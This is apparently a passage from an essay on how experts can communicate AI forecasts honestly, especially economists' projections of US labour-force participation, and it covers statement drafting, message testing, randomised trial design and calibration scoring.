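The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68, so the managers' figure had made a dangerous programme look almost perfectly safe.

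Price admits that the analogy with AI is loose. The Thiokol engineers knew the system whose failure they predicted, while AI researchers are warning about systems that do not exist yet. The engineers were also talking to people who could stop the launch, whereas newspaper readers have no such power over AI. Price answers that, with no institution responsible for hearing such warnings, everyone who can influence the debate has a duty to take them seriously.

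The arithmetic shows why an expert shouldn't round a small chance of extinction down to "no real risk". Even the sceptical forecasters' figure gives a large expected loss:

0.12% × 8 billion people ≈ 10 million deaths

But the same calculation would make almost any invented danger look urgent if the imagined harm were big enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, which is true of the worried experts but less clearly true of the sceptics. He also says little about the harm a false alarm could do. Slowing AI could delay new medical treatments, and that harm looks small compared with a 20% chance of extinction but much larger compared with a 0.12% chance.

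These objections concern how much to do about a small risk, and they don't justify hiding it. An expert who believes the chance is 0.12% can say so, explain why she thinks it is that low, and let others debate how much to do to reduce it. Saying only that AI "could wipe out humanity" would mislead people as much as hiding the risk would.

### Adding to a forecast without softening it

Doctors who now tell patients that they have cancer are not blunter people than their predecessors. They may ask how much the patient wants to know, sit with her while she takes it in, and explain the treatment. None of that changes the diagnosis. The same distinction works for AI forecasts:

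| What the expert does | Example | Does it soften the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the number or its meaning | Calling a 14% chance of rapid progress "remote" | Yes |
| Leaves out the bad end of a range | Giving 55% to 61% of adults in work or seeking it, and dropping the 45.5% | Yes |
| Adds context | Explaining that firms may take years to adopt new technology | No, if the forecast has not already allowed for it |
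| Adds support | Telling workers whom to ask about retraining grants | No, if the grants exist |
| Adds an action | Suggesting that a worker build up savings before deciding to resign | No |

Adding context needs the most care because the forecast may already account for it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey considered slow adoption when they gave their forecasts, so a journalist who adds "but adoption may be slow" after their number encourages readers to count that possibility twice.

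Experts can also mislead people by overselling the available support or the steps people can take. Telling call-centre workers that retraining will protect them would also soften the forecast, because retraining has a mixed record. Northern Rock's customers stopped queuing to withdraw their savings when the government guaranteed the money, but a forecaster can't make that kind of guarantee. She can tell people what help exists and that it may not be enough.

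Experts can be honest about a number and still choose when and how to give it. In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, played down how well masks worked, and he later explained that he did so partly to save them for hospital staff. Lepoutre, who defends some falsehoods, has misgivings about this. Fauci could have said that masks probably helped and that nurses needed them first. Some people would have bought masks anyway, but he would not have had to take the statement back.

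## How can a public statement be drafted and tested?

Editors have put both alarming and calming headlines on the economists' forecasts. HCAMag ran "A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force, economists warn", while InvestmentNews ran "Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it" and added "at least not yet". Both articles included the same chart.

Neither headline is simply false. But HCAMag's readers could think that economists expect AI to cost 10 million jobs, and InvestmentNews's readers could think that economists see no real danger to jobs. A statement of about 150 words can avoid both mistakes:

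> **A smaller share of Americans may be in the workforce in 2050, especially if AI improves fast.** About 62% of Americans aged 16 and over now work or are looking for work. Economists surveyed in 2025–26 expect that share to fall to about 59% by 2050 even if AI improves slowly, largely because the population is ageing. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 62% in 2050. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expect the share to fall further, to about 55%. They think such rapid progress is unlikely (a 14% chance), and they are unsure how much it would matter. If it happened, the typical economist sees an 80% chance that the share would be between 45% and 61%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of heavy job losses by 2030. None of these figures is the chance that you will lose your job. Before you resign or pay for a long course, it may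 help to ask how your employer plans to use AI, and to build up savings if you can.

### Why each part is there

The revised statement puts the condition (rapid progress by 2030) next to its probability because the 55% means little without both. It drops "warn" because the economists were answering a questionnaire, and the 10 million because that figure comes from a rough subtraction. Readers can see the same gap by comparing 59% with 55%.

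Including today's 62% lets readers see how far the share might fall. A comparison with the past would be more vivid but could mislead. Karger and colleagues point out that the annual rate has not been below 60% since the 1960s, but far fewer women had paid jobs then. They also compare AI's possible effect with the fall from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020. Readers would probably associate that fall with lockdowns and a quick recovery, whereas the economists mean a lasting change.

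The headline uses 2050 because the biggest changes come late. For readers deciding what to do in the next few years, an editor could instead use the economists' forecasts for early 2030: 61.5% if AI improves slowly and 59.3% if it improves rapidly.

Rounding the low end of the range from 45.5% down to 45% makes it easier to remember without making the economists seem surer than they are. The two dissenting views are in different paragraphs because the Congressional Budget Office disagrees about the general trend, while Amodei disagrees about how soon people will lose their jobs to AI. The Congressional Budget Office's 62% therefore belongs beside the economists' 59%.

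The statement ends with modest advice because there is little else to offer. In the rapid scenario, economists expected a national retraining programme to keep about 2.76 million more people in the labor force, but gave only a 10% chance that the government would introduce one, according to Karger and colleagues. Telling readers to rely on such a programme would falsely reassure them.

### Trying the draft on a few people

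Even the best guidelines cannot replace testing a message on its intended audience, according to *Developing Effective Communication* from the CDC, the US public health agency. WHO's *Message testing during an epidemic or pandemic* recommends having specialists check the facts first, so that nobody wastes time testing a message that is wrong. One of the surveyed economists could do this check in a few minutes.

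CDC's *Small-Scale Testing* describes a paraphrase test that takes one to three days. The tester writes "Stop Here" after each paragraph or important sentence, then interviews three to nine people separately. Each person reads to the first mark and explains that part in their own words. The tester writes down the answer without correcting it, and makes clear that the test is of the writing, not the reader. The writer then fixes any passage that two or more people misunderstood and tests it again if there is time.

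The first sentence of this statement is likely to confuse some readers, who may conclude from "62% of people work or are looking for work" that the other 38% are unemployed. Most of the 38% are retired, studying or looking after family, and the unemployment rate was about 4% at the start of 2025. If two testers make this mistake, the writer should add a few words about who the other 38% are.

The upper limit of nine people has a bureaucratic explanation. US agencies generally need approval to put identical questions to ten or more people. With nine testers, the two-person rule can miss a fairly common mistake. If 20% of the audience would misread a sentence, the chance that at least two of nine testers do so is:

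1 − 0.8^9 − (9 × 0.2 × 0.8^8) ≈ 56%

A second round with nine new people raises the chance of catching it at least once to about 81%. When time is very short, both agencies suggest asking five people five questions in five minutes.

WHO's list of test questions needs changing for AI forecasts. Two of the questions are whether a message makes people feel safer and whether it makes them more likely to follow precautions. Those are sensible goals in an epidemic, when health officials know which precautions they want people to take, but an AI forecast that makes everybody feel safer may be misleading.

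### A trial with six groups

A paraphrase test shows whether people understand the statement, but not whether it improves their beliefs. The FDA's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* recommends a randomised trial to test that. A newspaper could not learn much by comparing readers who opened the article with readers who didn't, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. The guide gives the example of people who order from children's menus, who probably drink fewer martinis, though not because of the menus.

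| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No forecast | A news story about something else |
| Alarming headline | HCAMag's headline |
| Calming headline | InvestmentNews's headline |
| Statement | The statement without its last sentence |
| Statement with a chart | The same, plus the economists' range as 20 dots |
| Statement with actions | The whole statement, including the advice |

The test needs a group that reads no forecast because the FDA guide warns that merely mentioning a small risk can make people overestimate it. If that happens here, even the careful statement could leave people further from the experts' view than saying nothing would.

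The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

With d = 0.2, the study needs about 390 people per group, or roughly 2,350 in total. If worry is measured from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, d = 0.2 is a difference of half a point. Some people will not return for the follow-up survey. If a quarter drop out, the researchers need to start with about 520 per group, or 3,100 in all.

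A trial of this size could probably detect a moderate difference between the alarming headline and the statement. Adding a chart to the statement may well make a smaller difference. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, four times as many as in this trial. Because the trial allows so many comparisons, the researchers should name their main one in advance. The obvious choice is to compare the statement with the alarming headline on audience calibration.

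The researchers would measure five things straight after the reading and again about four weeks later:

- **Comprehension.** People choose what the 14% refers to, for example jobs, economists or the chance of rapid progress. This can only compare the three versions of the statement, because a headline doesn't contain the answers.
- **Audience calibration.** People give their own probabilities, which the researchers compare with the experts'.
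- **Worry.** People rate how worried they are about AI's effect on work.
- **Trust.** People rate the number and the economists separately, since a range can lower trust in one without lowering trust in the other.
- **Intended action.** People say what they plan to do, and the follow-up asks whether they did it.

The questions about action should be specific. The FDA guide notes that a plan to give blood at 3:15 today at a blood drive in one's building predicts donation better than a general wish to help others. So "Will you ask your manager about AI in the next two weeks?" is a better question than "Will you prepare for AI?" The researchers should also ask about resigning, because a rise in hasty resignations would count against the statement.

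An independent survey firm could run the trial without telling participants who wrote the statement, to make it harder for them to guess which answers the researchers want.

### Measuring audience calibration

To measure audience calibration, researchers could ask each reader for the chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, then calculate the average distance from the expert figure:

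D = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − e|

Here pᵢ is reader i's probability, e is the expert figure (14%) and n is the number of readers. Suppose four readers answer 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their distances from the expert figure are 9, 4, 6 and 46 points, so D, the average distance, is about 16 points. A lower D means the audience is better calibrated.

Comparing the readers' average with the experts' would be simpler but could hide large errors. If one reader says 0% and another says 28%, their average is exactly 14%, yet each is 14 points away. Something similar happened in Karger and colleagues' survey. The public's average was 18%, only four points above the economists', but a quarter of the public said 5% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. Their D must therefore have been at least:

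(25% × 9) + (25% × 11) = 5 points

A reader should also know how unsure the experts are. Researchers could test this by asking readers for a range for the 2050 share if AI progress is rapid, then averaging how far its low end is from 45.5% and its high end is from 61%. A reader who answers "exactly 55%" would match the economists' best guess but score badly on the range.

D measures agreement with experts, so it is only as good as their forecast. If the true chance of rapid progress is closer to 40%, a reader who says 40% is right, but the formula counts her as 26 points off. The true chance could well be that high, because forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress and the economists' survey closed in February 2026.

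Researchers could partly allow for this by counting any answer within the range given by the middle half of economists as zero distance. That range was a 7% to 20% chance of rapid progress, so a reader who said 18% would score zero and one who said 40% would score 20 points. This treats reasonable disagreement more fairly, but it doesn't help if nearly all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

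After 2030, researchers could score readers against what happened, using the square of the error:

| Reader's answer | Score if rapid progress happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Lower scores are better. Readers cannot judge from one event whose probabilities were sound, so the survey should include several questions whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as next autumn's participation rate.

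Readers can also score well right after reading by repeating the 14%, so the follow-up matters. If D returns to the level of the no-forecast group within four weeks, people learned the number only temporarily.

### Does worry follow the probability?

Raising or lowering worry does not necessarily make a statement better. One test in *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) is dose-response consistency, which means that people who face a higher dose of a hazard see more risk or are readier to act than people who face a lower dose. In a forecast, the stated probability can serve as the dose.

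Three more groups would read the same statement with only the chance of rapid progress changed, to 2%, 14% or 50%. Each person would see only one version, as newspaper readers do. If everyone saw all three, most would notice the pattern and report more worry for higher numbers. With about 390 people per group, the researchers could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

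Worry is proportionate if it rises from the 2% group to the 14% group and again to the 50% group. It doesn't have to rise 25-fold to match the increase from 2% to 50%, and a scale from 0 to 10 couldn't record that anyway. If all three groups are equally worried, they are reacting to the subject and ignoring the number.

Equal worry could also mean that people didn't believe the number, as may have happened with the 2026 date in Menon and Zhang's experiment. So the researchers should also ask readers what probability they would give the outcome after reading the statement. If readers' estimates rise with the stated number but their worry doesn't, their worry isn't proportionate. If their estimates don't rise either, they don't find the number credible.

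If readers' worry is proportionate, it should also rise with severity. To test this, additional groups could read that the share would fall to 58% or to 45%, with the probability held at 14%.

The 2% and 50% versions are false, so the researchers must tell everyone at the end that the real figure was 14%. Some people may still remember the false number, so the follow-up should check for this and correct them again. To avoid the deception, the researchers could use only true figures, telling one group that a quarter of the economists gave 7% or less and another that a quarter gave 20% or more. But those numbers are closer together, so the researchers would need a larger sample to detect a difference in worry.

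### Tools for comparing forecasts

Some people would rather make a forecast than read one, and Karger and colleagues built an online tool that lets them do so. Anyone can enter forecasts of AI's economic effects and receive an image that compares them with the economists' forecasts. The gap between one user's forecasts and the economists' is close to the distance that D averages.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is a public page that updates continuously. Its forecasters' median forecast is that US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. Anyone with an account can add a forecast (Metaculus, *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*), and the platform offers $35,000 in prizes (Metaculus, *Labor Automation Tournament*).

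Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) is more up to date than the economists' survey, but its typical question had only 27 active forecasters on 5 December 2026. It also tracks employment, not the share of adults working or looking for work, so a user can't check the economists' 55% against it.

Neither team seems to have published evidence that its tool changes what users believe. The nearest evidence comes from charts on other subjects. In 2017 Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman reported that people who predicted the data in a chart and explained it to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. Golin and Rauh's experiment was about automation, but all participants estimated their own risk first, so it cannot show whether guessing helps.

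To test the idea directly, researchers could add a seventh group to the trial and have its members guess the 14% and the 55% before they read the statement. Comparing the tools' users with non-users would not test it directly, because people who seek out a forecasting website are probably better informed already.
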